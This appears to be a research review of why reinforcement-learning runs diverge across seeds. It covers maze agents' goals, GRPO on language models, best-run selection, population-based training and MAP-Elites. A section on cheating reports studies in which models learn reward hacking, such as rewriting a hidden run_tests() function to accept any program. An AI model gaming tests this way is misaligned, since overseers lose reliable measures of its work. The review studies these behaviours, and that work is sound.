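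In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's small maze, where the shapes were visible, most agents still chose the yellow gem over the red line, so size isn't the whole explanation. Their choices there probably depended on the colour channels. A general preference for the trained colour can't explain the results, because many of the same agents chose a green line over the gem.

Agents in Brown and Young's experiment did not always favour shape over colour. In the fitted model, the strength of a feature is 8.9 for a cross and 6.1 for a ring or a plus, but only 3.5 for a diamond, less than the 4.5 for red and 4.8 for blue. An agent trained on a red cross mainly sought crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mainly sought red things. Black, the colour of the maze walls, had a strength of only 1.6. Whether colour or shape dominates therefore depends on the particular colour and shape and on their surroundings.

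Image classifiers give some idea of the seed's effect. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) trained 15 networks that differed only in their seeds and had nearly identical accuracy. They then tested whether each network matched an object to one of the same shape or one of the same colour. On 50 such sets of pictures, the networks matched by shape 63 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. That is a difference of two or three sets out of 50, though Ritter and colleagues call the variability large. The preference also fluctuated within a single network during training, by up to three standard deviations, so some of the difference between seeds may depend on when training stopped. The seed changed how strongly these networks preferred shape, but all of them developed that preference, whereas in the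 mazes with a green line the seed could reverse the agent's choice.

### When is "goal" a fair word?

Langosco and colleagues offer a formal test, based on whether an agent's path looks more like the work of a goal-seeker or of a simple machine with fixed reactions. They compare two probabilities for a path:

- the average probability of the path over many possible goals, assuming that the agent mostly moves towards its goal
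- the average probability of the path over many possible rules that choose a move from what is directly ahead, such as a wall or an empty cell

If the first is larger, the path counts as goal-directed. In a 20-by-20 grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths to the goal's former location were goal-directed, and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a familiar route. The researchers generated these paths with a script and did not apply the test to their trained agents. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger environments.

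A tester has to rule out other descriptions of an agent's goal one at a time. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached it, the agent went through and kept going right. Yet the agent's critic, the part that estimates future reward, gave its highest value to positions just before the wall. "Move right" therefore describes the agent's behaviour fairly well, but not what its critic learned.

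An agent that uses the green channel is better described as "goes to whatever is bright in the green channel" than as "prefers yellow", because the first description predicts more of its choices. It passes over a red line on a black background because the line is invisible in that channel. Since the agent also finds its way to whatever is bright in the green channel efficiently from new starting points, it is reasonable to call this a behavioural goal.

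Brown and Young's agents are the strongest candidates for having goals, because one set of scores predicts their choices across hundreds of pairs of objects. But a network that turns towards whichever object produces the stronger visual response would also choose consistently. The scores are good evidence of what an agent will approach, but much weaker evidence that it represents a goal or plans how to achieve it.

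## Do training runs also diverge when reinforcement learning starts from a language model?

Most of the agents described so far began with random weights and had to learn everything by acting. A language model has already learned to predict text before reinforcement learning begins, so its first attempts at a maths problem or a programming task are often sensible. Every run also starts from the same trained network, and a new seed mainly changes the order of the problems and the words the model samples. As a result, separate runs often reach similar final scores. But a run can still miss a rare solution, or find a way to cheat that another run never finds.

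### Scoring attempts in groups

In a common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the program compares their rewards. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, give the score of attempt i as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group's average reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε)

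where rᵢ is the attempt's reward and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If one attempt in a group of eight earns 1 and the others earn 0, the success scores about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The same happens if all eight succeed.

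Suppose a correct attempt has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The chance that a group of eight contains no success is 0.999⁸, or about 99.2 per cent. A single update uses many groups, however. Khatri and colleagues' standard update used 768 attempts, which would make 96 groups of eight. If every problem were equally hard, the chances would be:

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Groups of 8 with no success | Updates with no success | Average wait for a success |
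|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 92.3% | 0.04% | 1 update |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.2% | 46% | 2 updates |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.99% | 99.2% | 131 updates |
| 1 in 10 million | over 99.99% | 99.99% | 13,000 updates |

At a rate of 1 in 1,000 attempts, the model is therefore likely to find a trick that works on every problem but can easily miss a solution that works on only one, because it makes few attempts at each problem. If a problem comes up ten times during training, the model makes 80 attempts at it and still has a 92 per cent chance of never solving it. Sparse-reward tasks involve the same wait for a first success, but here the length of the wait depends on what the language model already tends to produce.

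### Repeated tests and repeated training

A language model usually samples its answers, so one finished model can get different scores on the same test. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine finished models 20 times each on three sets of maths problems. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points, and the most variation on AIME'24, which has only 30 problems. The 15-point figure may be a range rather than a standard deviation, since independent answers to 30 problems can't give a standard deviation above about 9 points.

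All of this variation comes from retesting the same models without retraining them, so it doesn't measure differences between training runs. The researchers recommend averaging at least ten tests, which cuts the noise to about a third. The noise matters for published claims because, for several models that developers had trained further with reinforcement learning, the gain on AIME'24 was within the range of scores the starting model got on repeated tests.

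*Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) is more explicit than most reports about where its ± values come from. It gives one model's score as 54.2 ± 6.4 on AIME'24 and 92.4 ± 0.6 on a larger set of problems. The ± comes from four rounds of testing, not from independent training runs.

A result can also be statistically significant in one run and fail to hold in the next. *Why2Speak* (2026) measured how strongly a model's decisions depend on its reasoning, using three seeds for each of two rewards. With a reward for accuracy, the results were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each was statistically significant within its own run, so a researcher who had trained only the second seed would have confidently reported the opposite effect. With a reward for faithful reasoning, the results were +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. The averages for the two rewards differ by 0.056,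 less than the standard deviation of the three accuracy runs (0.091).

### How far apart are the final scores?

Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model three times on maths problems with the same recipe. They described each run by a curve

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

where C is the computing used, R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling that the run approaches, C_mid is the computing needed for half the gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The ceiling was about 0.61, with a margin of ±0.02 between runs. Test noise contributed little, because each point on the curve averages 16 attempts at 1,000 problems. The researchers used the margin to judge changes to the recipe. In an earlier version of the recipe, for example, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, far more than the runs differed.

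*Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) found similarly close scores in programming, with three seeds per setting. The standard deviation was at most about 0.5 percentage points for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1.0 for a 7-billion-parameter one. The language-model runs in *What Broke & Why* varied far more, with a standard deviation of about 5 points. Three seeds can also easily miss occasional failures.

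The spread between runs may also have sources other than reinforcement learning. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 for three repeats of a fine-tune that apparently used only worked examples. The weakest model left out the requested answer line 41 per cent of the time, against 10 and 3 per cent for the others, so at least part of its lower score probably reflects formatting rather than worse reasoning.

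None of these studies retrained a frontier model (one of the most capable models from the large laboratories). Khatri and colleagues did their largest run, which took 100,000 GPU-hours, only once. When a laboratory publishes results for a single finished model, outsiders can't estimate how different a second run would have been.

### A click that only some runs learn

*Teach it to stop, not just to click* (Sahu and Pandey, 2026) gives the clearest sign of a split between success and failure. The paper studies a 35-billion-parameter agent that operates websites from screenshots. On a copy of a job site, the agent never clicked the "Remote" filter because it wrongly treated the filter as already on. After ten training runs, about 40 per cent of the resulting agents clicked correctly on roughly 9 per cent of the test screenshots, while the other 60 per cent did so on roughly 80 per cent.

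The training was only partly reinforcement learning. It combined a GRPO term with imitation, in which the agent learned to copy the action that a second AI model gave as correct. For two of the study's other tasks, the researchers used imitation alone.

The evidence for two separate groups is weak. Sahu and Pandey used a dip test, which measures how far a set of results departs from a distribution with a single peak. They got p = 0.07 and treat this as ruling out a single peak, but it is above the usual threshold of 0.05. A model with two groups also fitted the results better than a model with one, though ten results are few for either method. There is much stronger evidence that the runs differed greatly. In a separate set of five seeds, the success rates were 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76. An earlier draft of the paper reported no correct clicks in 14 tests and concluded that this kind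 of training couldn't teach the click.

To find the source of the variation, the researchers collected three batches of the untrained agent's attempts and trained with eight seeds on each batch. Their estimates imply these shares of the variance:

| Source | Standard deviation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Batch of recorded attempts | 0.26 | 48% |
| Unexplained differences between runs | 0.22 | 34% |
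| Training seed | 0.12 | 10% |
| Choice of test screenshots | 0.10 | 7% |

Reseeding therefore explained about a tenth of the variance, but chance also partly determined the agent's attempts, which the researchers recorded before training began. In on-policy learning, a new seed would have changed this data too. The 48 per cent figure is rough because it is based on only three batches. Unexplained differences can also be large. When Sahu and Pandey trained twice with identical settings, one agent scored 0.05 and the other 0.86.

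In another of their experiments, the right action was too rare for reward to reinforce. On a shopping task, the agent had to stop after placing an order, but it hadn't stopped in any of 15 recorded situations. It never learned to stop in three runs with the GRPO term alone, but it stopped every time in three runs with imitation alone. The researchers did not test the two terms separately for the "Remote" click, so they can't say whether reinforcement learning, imitation or the combination caused the split there.

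### Long plateaus and sudden success

Reinforcement learning on a language model can also produce a long stretch with little improvement followed by a jump in performance. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write programs in an invented puzzle language. Each program had to sort robots by the sequence of coloured tape they carried. Before training, the model failed all 128 attempts at each of the 100 test problems. Those 12,800 failures put its success rate below about 1 in 4,300.

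Plain GRPO made no progress when only a perfect program earned a reward. Each update used 768 attempts, so a success rate of 1 in 4,300 would have produced a success about every six updates. The true rate was probably much lower.

Sun and colleagues then began training with partial credit for each test case that a program passed. Improvement soon stalled with fewer than 1 per cent of programs passing every test, but these successes were now frequent enough to reinforce. When the researchers switched back to rewarding only programs that passed every test, the success rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 more updates, then rose suddenly to nearly 100 per cent.

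On a harder family of puzzles, partial credit helped the model pass somewhat more test cases, but it never wrote a perfect program. After practising on one set of intermediate puzzles, the model mastered the original task, but after practising on another set of similar difficulty, its success rate stayed low. The puzzles that helped involved finding patterns in the tape, as the original task did, whereas the others treated the colours as digits of a number.

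These experiments compare training recipes but don't compare seeds, so they don't show how much the timing of the jump varies between seeds. Under the waiting-time model, the timing should vary a lot only if successes are rare during the plateau, and even a 0.5 per cent success rate would give about four successes per update.

### Which runs learn to cheat?

Reward hacking is when a model earns a reward without doing the task, for instance by changing the tests meant to check its program. If a model often cheats before training, every seed is likely to reinforce the cheating. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), cheats rose from 56 per cent of a model's answers at the start of training to an average of 98 per cent by the end, with an increase in all five seeds. Correct answers fell from 31 to 2 per cent. Each run sampled only 320 answers, but at that starting rate almost every group of eight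 would contain a cheat.

Whether a model will learn a rarer trick can be roughly forecast by multiplying how often the model tries it by how often the grader accepts it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) uses this product to predict which of 14 kinds of fake answer a model will learn to give. With 256 answers per update, a fake that the grader always accepts would earn about 0.8 rewards per update if the model gave it in 0.3 per cent of answers, and about 10 if the model gave it in 4 per cent. The study deliberately varies these starting rates between seeds, so any differences between its three seeds are not due to chance alone.

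*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests a similar explanation for why cheating did not appear in two of its settings. The researchers suspect that the model hardly ever produced the exploitable behaviour there and might have found it with much more training.

How often a model cheats before training is not enough to predict when cheating will take over. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 GRPO runs on programming problems. In most of them, the prompt said that a function called run_tests() would check the program but didn't show the function, so the model could write its own version that accepted anything. The onset of cheating was defined as the first update in which the model cheated in at least half of its attempts. Models that cheated more before training sometimes reached onset later than models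 that cheated less. More attempts per problem could make the onset earlier, as we would expect if the model first has to find the trick by chance.

Deng and colleagues trained ten seeds with each of eight recipes, which let them directly measure how much chance affects the time of onset. They repeatedly split each recipe's ten runs in half and used the median onset in one half to predict the median in the other. The predictions were off by 24 per cent on average. The error was 9 per cent when the easiest problems came first and 45 per cent when the problems most prone to cheating came last.

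When cheating never took over in a run, the paper records its onset as the last update of training, and it gives no count of these runs. For a recipe with a lower learning rate, the prediction error was exactly zero. This would happen if most of those runs never reached the threshold and were all recorded with the same onset, but the paper doesn't report this.

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives only overall rates of cheating, not the number of runs that cheated. Without a penalty for cheating, 82 to 91 per cent of the programs that passed the visible tests did so by cheating, depending on the training settings. A rate of 85 per cent could mean that every run cheats about that often, or that most runs cheat almost every time and a few do not cheat. The study was also designed to encourage cheating, with standard prompts that tell the agent to make the tests pass "by any means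 necessary".

In a run with little cheating, the model may not have discovered how to cheat yet. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) tested this by extending all its runs on a set of easier programming problems from 400 to 800 updates. If chance discovery were all that was missing, cheating should have increased in some of the runs that had less of it, but each seed's cheating rate stayed almost the same. The researchers conclude that training had settled by 400 updates. On easier problems, honest programs earn rewards more often, which may keep cheating from taking over. The result may not carry over to harder problems, where honest attempts seldom succeed.

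## What does choosing the best run select for?

When training runs differ, researchers rarely publish or use all of them. Many keep only the highest-scoring agents. Some also select during training, by replacing weak agents with copies of strong ones. In both cases, the agents others see are not a random sample of what the training method produces.

### Reporting only the best runs

Henderson and colleagues call it "not uncommon" for papers to report the top few of several runs, and they name two examples. One is *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016). It introduced A3C, a method in which many copies of an agent play at once and update a shared network. Mnih and colleagues compared how quickly A3C, three related methods and an older program called DQN learned five Atari games. For DQN, they averaged five runs with different seeds and fixed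 settings. For each of the new methods, they ran 50 experiments, each with a randomly drawn learning rate, and averaged the best five.

Some of the best five runs presumably did well because of good learning rates, and finding those is ordinary tuning. But the procedure also favours lucky runs. If all 50 scores came from the same bell curve, the best five would average about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, so the new methods would seem to beat an equally good rival judged on five unselected runs. Mnih and colleagues disclose the selection and plot all 50 A3C runs for each game, which shows good scores over a wide range of learning rates. For their main comparison, on 57 games, they tuned the settings on six games and then fixed them.

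Islam and colleagues found that several well-known codebases, including one they used, contain code that searches for the best random seed. They also warn against reporting the highest average return instead of the overall average. In their own TRPO results, reporting the highest average raises the HalfCheetah figure by 4 per cent, from 5,011 to 5,197, and the Hopper figure by 44 per cent, from 2,421 to 3,476.

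### Picking seeds as a multiple-comparisons problem

*Let's Play Again* (Clary, Foley and colleagues, 2019) explains why the best run's score is misleading. In statistics, a multiple-comparisons procedure is any process that generates several candidates, estimates a score for each with some error, and keeps the one with the highest estimate. The error in that estimate tends to be in the candidate's favour, so the estimate overstates how good the candidate is.

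Suppose 50 agents are equally good and average 100 points, with a standard deviation of 30 from game to game. If a researcher tests each agent on ten games, the best of the 50 averages will be about 121. If the researcher tests that agent again, it will average about 100. Testing each agent on 100 games instead lowers the expected best average to about 107, and comparing more agents raises it.

Picking the agent with the highest score in a single game is worse, because it favours erratic agents. Over 100 games, an agent that averages 100 with a standard deviation of 10 will have a best score of about 125. One that averages 90 with a standard deviation of 40 will reach about 190, so the researcher would choose the weaker agent.

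To see how much real agents vary, Clary and colleagues trained three algorithms on five Atari games with ten seeds each, then tested every agent on 100 games. In one set of ten, all the agents had similar score distributions. Testing each of those agents a few times and keeping the best would mostly have selected for luck in the test games. In Space Invaders, the scores fell into two groups only when the researchers pooled the seeds, so the choice of seed mattered there. In Qbert, agents trained with the A2C algorithm had two groups of scores within a single seed, and their average of 2,425 was among the rarest scores.

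Clary and colleagues suggest several corrections, such as testing the chosen agent on new games, or using some of the test games to choose the agent and the rest to measure its performance. Either gives a fair estimate of how good that agent is, which is enough for someone who only wants to use it, but not for someone who wants to train another.

### How a rare strategy becomes the published one

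Selection also distorts the picture of which strategies a training method produces. Suppose one strategy arises in 2 per cent of runs and always scores higher than the alternatives. A team that trains 50 agents and publishes the best one will publish this strategy whenever at least one run finds it, which has a probability of

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

Readers may mistake the strategy for the normal result, but if they train five agents themselves, there is a 90 per cent chance that none will use it. If two teams each publish the best of 50 runs, both will report the rare strategy about 40 per cent of the time, which would look like a successful replication.

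The effect is smaller if the strategy's scores overlap with the others. For bell-shaped scores, the chances are:

| Scores of runs that use the rare strategy | Chance that the best of 50 runs uses it |
|---|---|
| Same as the other runs | 2% |
| One standard deviation higher on average | 12% |
| Same average, but twice the spread | 13% |
| Two standard deviations higher on average | 33% |
| Always higher | 64% |

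A strategy can therefore become over-represented by being erratic as well as by being good.

The Qbert runs in "Back to Basics" are probably a real example. The run that seems to have found the bug scored about 16 times as much as the next best, so anyone who kept the best of the three main runs would have kept the agent that exploits the bug.

### Selection during training

Population-based training selects repeatedly instead of once at the end. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced it as a way of tuning a program's settings while it learns. In one version for reinforcement learning, it works like this:

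1. **Start.** The program creates 10 to 80 agents, each with its own random starting weights and its own settings, such as the learning rate.
2. **Train.** All the agents learn in parallel in the ordinary way, for 1 to 10 million steps.
3. **Compare.** The program ranks them by their rewards in their last ten episodes.
4. **Copy.** Each agent in the bottom 20 per cent discards its own weights and settings and takes those of a random agent from the top 20 per cent.
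5. **Perturb.** The program multiplies each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2, at random.
6. **Continue.** The agents go back to step 2. When training ends, the program returns the best one.

Each comparison uses only ten episodes, so it has the problem that Clary and colleagues describe, and the program will copy some agents that were just lucky in their recent episodes. Another version copies an agent only if it passes a t-test against the one it would replace.

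The researchers compared this method with the best of an equal number of independent runs with random settings, so both benefited from selection. On 15 tasks in a 3D environment, with 40 agents, copying raised the average score from 93 to 106 per cent of human performance. On the Atari game Amidar, increasing the number of independent agents from 10 to 80 raised the best score from 1,742 to 2,055. With copying, the same increase raised it from 1,511 to 3,018. With only ten agents, copying did worse than independent training on two of four Atari games. The researchers explain that the method is greedy. It favours whatever works best now, so a small population can get stuck.

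Copying also spreads lucky discoveries. If a single run takes 100,000 episodes on average to find a sparse reward, 40 agents need an average of 2,500 episodes each before one of them finds it, and its copies then inherit what it learned. This makes the population's score depend less on luck, but everything its members have learned about the reward may come from one agent's discovery.

The evidence is less clear on how much copying helps without changes to the settings. In a test on four of the 3D tasks, copying weights alone beat independent training on two and did worse on the other two. Copying both weights and settings improved all four. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) found that a population can perform much better by copying its luckier members, even without tuning the settings.

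Researchers may still pick the best result at the end. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) compares a population of 8 language models with one of 16 on a set of puzzles. The larger population's best test score was 1.6 percentage points higher, 80.96 against 79.36. Each figure is the highest single evaluation of any member, and 16 members have more chances of a lucky evaluation than 8. One run of each size is not enough to tell how much of the gain is due to luck.

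### One surviving lineage

Each agent in a population descends from one of the agents that started training. When the program overwrites the last descendant of a starting agent, that lineage ends. Copying never creates a new lineage, so the number of lineages can fall but never rise.

Jaderberg and colleagues drew family trees for a population of Atari agents and a population of image generators. In each, every final agent descended from a single starting agent. Several lineages had survived for a long time before one took over, so the program tried different solutions for a while.

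A lineage can take over without being better than the others. Suppose 40 agents are equally good, so their ranks are random, and in each round the bottom eight copy the top eight. A standard approximation from population genetics gives about 130 rounds until only one lineage is left. Each starting agent has a 1 in 40 chance of being that lineage's ancestor. Real differences in score speed up the process and improve the better agents' chances.

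Agreement within a population is therefore weak evidence that a task favours a particular strategy. Researchers would have to train several populations separately and compare them to find out whether it does.

### Evolved rewards in Capture the Flag

The Capture the Flag agents show that selection can change what agents are rewarded for. A win or loss at the end of a five-minute game is a very sparse reward, and agents trained on it alone learned nothing. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore gave each of their 30 agents an internal reward that assigned points to 13 events, such as picking up the enemy flag or tagging an opponent. The agents started with different random point values and learned to maximise their own totals.

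The program periodically estimated how likely one agent's team was to beat another's. The weaker agent could then copy the stronger one's network, settings and internal reward. After copying, each setting and reward value had a 5 per cent chance of changing by 20 per cent up or down, and the agent then trained for at least 1,000 games before it could change again. Reinforcement learning trained each agent to earn more of its internal reward, while the copying favoured internal rewards that led to wins.

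Early in training, the agents got a large reward for picking up the enemy's flag. As they improved, this reward shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for letting the enemy capture a flag both doubled. The larger penalty may explain why home defence became more common again late in training, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

In a separate test without opponents, agents rewarded with the game's standard points collected 14 flags per match, while otherwise identical agents with evolved rewards collected 23. The researchers averaged over 10,000 matches, so test noise is negligible, but they don't show how much the result would vary between separately trained populations or whether another population would have evolved similar rewards. They list greedy selection and the difficulty of keeping the population diverse as limitations.

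### When short-term winners take over

Doulazmi and colleagues trace this greediness to how often the program selects agents. Lowering an agent's learning rate often raises its score at once, because the agent stops making large changes and refines its current strategy. Agents with higher learning rates may have a better chance of finding a new strategy, but they score lower at the next comparison and the program replaces them. After several rounds, all the agents may be refining the same mediocre strategy at low learning rates. Repeated copying also makes the agents more alike, even if their settings never change. Over long training, the population can fall behind independent runs with random settings.

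Selecting less often gives slow starters more time but also keeps poor agents for longer. Doulazmi and colleagues therefore split 32 agents into four groups of eight. The fastest group selects after every million steps, the slowest after every 50 million. If an agent from a slower group outperforms one in a faster group, the faster group can copy both its weights and its settings. Slower groups copy only weights from faster ones, which protects them from settings that work only in the short term. In simulated movement tasks with seven seeds, this method gave higher final rewards than ordinary population-based training. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (2025) instead restarts the search for settings during training and partly resets the weights by shrinking them and adding noise.

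Both methods still rank agents by score. They give an agent that improves slowly at first a better chance if it eventually scores higher, but they don't protect a strategy that scores the same as its rivals. Keeping such a strategy requires a method designed to maintain different behaviours.

### Goals that the score does not measure

Suppose a starting population is half door-seekers and half corner-seekers, and both kinds score the same in training, as in the first maze. A researcher who keeps the best-scoring agent has an even chance of getting either goal. Population-based training also leaves the odds even, but the final population will probably contain only one kind of agent.

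*Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026) models population-based training as a process that copies each agent with probability proportional to e^F, where F is the agent's measured score. An agent that scores d higher than another is therefore e^d times as likely to be copied. If agents pursuing the two goals score equally, they are equally likely to be copied.

A small advantage can have a large effect over many rounds. Suppose every network is replaced in each round, a goal adds 0.1 to F, and 2 per cent of a very large population starts with that goal. The goal would reach half the population after about 39 rounds. If only one agent in a population of 50 starts with it, the same approach from population genetics gives it about an 18 per cent chance of taking over, compared with 2 per cent if it had no advantage.

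A goal can also spread without affecting the score, because the program copies whole networks. If a corner-seeking agent happens to have the best learning rate, its descendants may take over for that reason, and they will inherit its preference for the corner. Selection by training score also wouldn't favour an unusual preference like that of the one agent in 512 that preferred the white gem. But if such an agent made a lucky discovery elsewhere in the task, its preference could spread to a whole population.

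The experiments with population-based training support only part of this argument. They show that copying can raise the measured score and that a single lineage can take over. None of them tested whether agents pursued different goals in new situations, so the conclusion about goals is a deduction. It assumes that copies keep the goals they inherit, which further training could change. Brown and Young's agents often kept earlier preferences through a second stage of training, which makes the assumption plausible.

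### Can selection remove a bad goal?

Selection can work against an unwanted goal if the test measures it. If the program ranked agents in mazes where the door had moved, agents that seek the corner would score badly and the program would replace them. Population-based training allows this because the score used to rank agents can differ from the reward they learn from.

Jaderberg and colleagues demonstrate the idea with two agents that try to maximise 1.2 − (x² + y²), starting from x = y = 0.9. One agent can improve only x and the other only y, so each gets stuck at about 0.4 on its own. When the weaker agent copies the stronger one every four steps and slightly changes its direction, they reach the maximum of 1.2.

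The approach also worked on larger problems outside reinforcement learning. Translation programs normally learn to predict the next word, but the researchers ranked theirs by BLEU, a standard score for whole translations. This raised BLEU on the final test from 22.30 to 22.65. For image generators, they ranked the population by one measure of image quality and reported a related one, to avoid overfitting the reported score, which rose from 6.45 to 6.89. These results show that selection can improve a measure that training doesn't optimise directly, but they don't show that selection can remove an unwanted goal.

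How well a goal test would work depends on how common the unwanted goal is. Suppose a share b of agents has the wrong goal, a fraction f of those pass the test anyway, and every agent with the right goal passes. Among the agents that pass, the share with the wrong goal is

bf / (bf + 1 − b)

When f is 5 per cent and the population is evenly split, about 5 per cent of the agents that pass the test have the wrong goal. But if 98 per cent of the agents start with the wrong goal, 71 per cent of those that pass still have it. The test removes most of the bad agents in both cases, but in the second there are very few good ones to keep.

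Repeating the same test in every round may not help much, because the program copies the agents that passed, including those with the wrong goal. If the test doesn't distinguish their goal from the right one, their copies will pass too. Researchers would need a different kind of test to find these agents, just as the green line separated maze agents that had made the same choice when the line was red.

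## Can alternative strategies be found on purpose?

A goal test can only distinguish between agents that have already been trained. If nearly all of them have the same goal or use the same strategy, researchers first need a way to produce others. The simplest way is to train again with a new seed, but this is slow because each run starts with no information about what earlier runs found.

### The cost of reseeding

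Suppose training is equally likely to end at any of four solutions. The first run always finds a new one, the next does so with probability 3/4, and the chance keeps falling as fewer solutions remain. The average number of runs needed to see all four is

4/4 + 4/3 + 4/2 + 4/1 ≈ 8.3

Finding every solution takes many more runs when some are much rarer than others. If one solution arises in 97 per cent of runs and the other three in 1 per cent each, seeing all four takes about 183 runs on average. A solution that arises once in 500 runs takes 500 runs on average to appear. At 40 minutes of GPU time per run, as in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's small maze, 500 runs take two weeks on one GPU. At 40 hours per run, as in the original version, they take more than two years.

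One advantage of reseeding over a directed search is that it shows how often ordinary training produces each solution. A directed search may find strategies that ordinary training would almost never reach.

### MAP-Elites

Quality-diversity search looks for a collection of solutions that are each good and behave differently. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) defines it with two functions, one that scores a solution and one that describes its behaviour as a short list of numbers. A widely used version is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) set out in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*:

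1. **Choose.** The user picks a score and a few behaviour measures. In the maze, the measures could be the share of steps an agent spends in the left half and the share it spends in the top half.
2. **Divide.** The user cuts each measure into ranges, which gives a grid of cells. Two measures with five ranges each make 25 cells.
3. **Start.** The program generates random solutions, tests them, and puts each in the cell that matches its behaviour.
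4. **Mutate.** The program picks a filled cell at random, copies the solution stored there, and randomly changes the copy.
5. **Keep the best.** The program tests the copy and finds its cell. It stores the copy if the cell is empty or if the copy scores higher than the current occupant, which it then discards.
6. **Repeat.** The program returns to step 4 until it runs out of time.

An agent that follows the left wall and then the top wall spends about 75 per cent of its steps in the left half and about 75 per cent in the top half. An agent that takes the bottom route spends about 25 per cent in each. The two agents fall in different cells, so neither can replace the other. Even a 40-step route survives if no shorter route shares its cell. In population-based training, by contrast, all the agents compete for the same places.

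Searching all the cells together also helps, because a small change to a good solution in one cell can produce a good solution for another. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than a separate search for that cell did. Some cells may stay empty, either because no such solution exists or because the search never finds one.

### A robot with a missing leg

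In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) used MAP-Elites to give a six-legged robot a set of gaits to try after an injury. Each gait depends on 36 numbers. The program scored gaits by the distance walked in five seconds and sorted them by the share of time each leg touched the ground. With five levels per leg, the grid had 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. Testing 40 million gaits in simulation took two weeks on a 16-core computer and filled about 13,000 cells.

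When the real robot slows down, it tries the gait with the best predicted speed, measures how fast it actually walks, and adjusts its predictions for similar gaits. It stops once a tested gait reaches 90 per cent of the best speed still predicted. The researchers built eight separate maps and ran five trials with each, so every median below comes from 40 trials:

| Condition | Standard gait (m/s) | Gait from the map (m/s) |
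|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

Across the four kinds of damage, the robot typically needed eight tests and about a minute. Simulations suggest that most of the benefit came from the map. After 17 tests, the full method reached 0.26 m/s. Picking gaits from the map at random and keeping the fastest reached 0.21 m/s, while searching the 36 numbers directly reached 0.04 m/s.

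Cully and colleagues also compared MAP-Elites with random sampling, giving each 20 million simulated gaits. MAP-Elites filled 83 per cent of the cells and random sampling filled 55 per cent. The average speed in the filled cells was 0.22 m/s for MAP-Elites and 0.06 m/s for random sampling, and the best speeds were 0.40 m/s and 0.21 m/s. Random sampling is not quite equivalent to reseeding, because a new seed would start a new training run and the random gaits had no training.

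The gaits differ greatly, but they are all ways of reaching the same goal, because the search scored each one on how far it moved the robot forward.

### Adding gradients

Random changes work well enough for 36 numbers, but a neural network may have a million weights, and changing them at random rarely improves the network. *Structure-Conditioned Actor-Critic Branches for Quality-Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes several methods that therefore add policy gradients to the search. PGA-MAP-Elites uses them to improve the agents stored in the grid. Other methods use gradients to steer agents towards behaviours the search has seldom reached, or train a single network that can produce a policy for any requested cell.

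Researchers have also applied quality-diversity search to language models. *EliteReplay* (2026) uses MAP-Elites to collect different correct answers to the same questions, then shows them to the model again during reinforcement learning. The number of filled cells rose from 1,132 after the initial sampling to 2,708 after eight rounds of mutation. The extra attempts could explain some of that rise, so the study also compared MAP-Elites with plain repeated sampling at 72,000 attempts each. On questions where each method had stored at least two answers, two MAP-Elites answers used different strategies 66.2 per cent of the time, compared with 45.5 per cent for plain sampling.

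Giving the stored answers more weight in training slightly lowered the model's success rate on a first attempt, from 53.4 per cent at a weight of 0.02 to 50.3 per cent at 0.15. The chance that at least one of 128 attempts succeeded stayed between 73 and 75 per cent.

*EliteReplay* compares the grammatical structure of two answers' code to determine whether they use different strategies. Programs with different structures can still carry out the same idea, so this comparison may overstate how much the strategies differ. All the stored answers are correct, so this is again a search for different ways to do one task.

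### Who chooses the behaviour measures?

The main objection to MAP-Elites is that people have to decide in advance which differences matter. The choice hardly affected the walking robot, which recovered about as well when Cully and colleagues picked six measures at random from a list of 63.

The choice of behaviour measure mattered more for a robot arm that had to drop a ball into a bin, where the only measure was the gripper's final position. The arm reached the bin in all 15 trials for 12 of 14 kinds of damage, but in only 60 and 80 per cent for the other two. The map did not contain the movements that would have worked in those two cases, and the researchers mainly blame their choice of measure.

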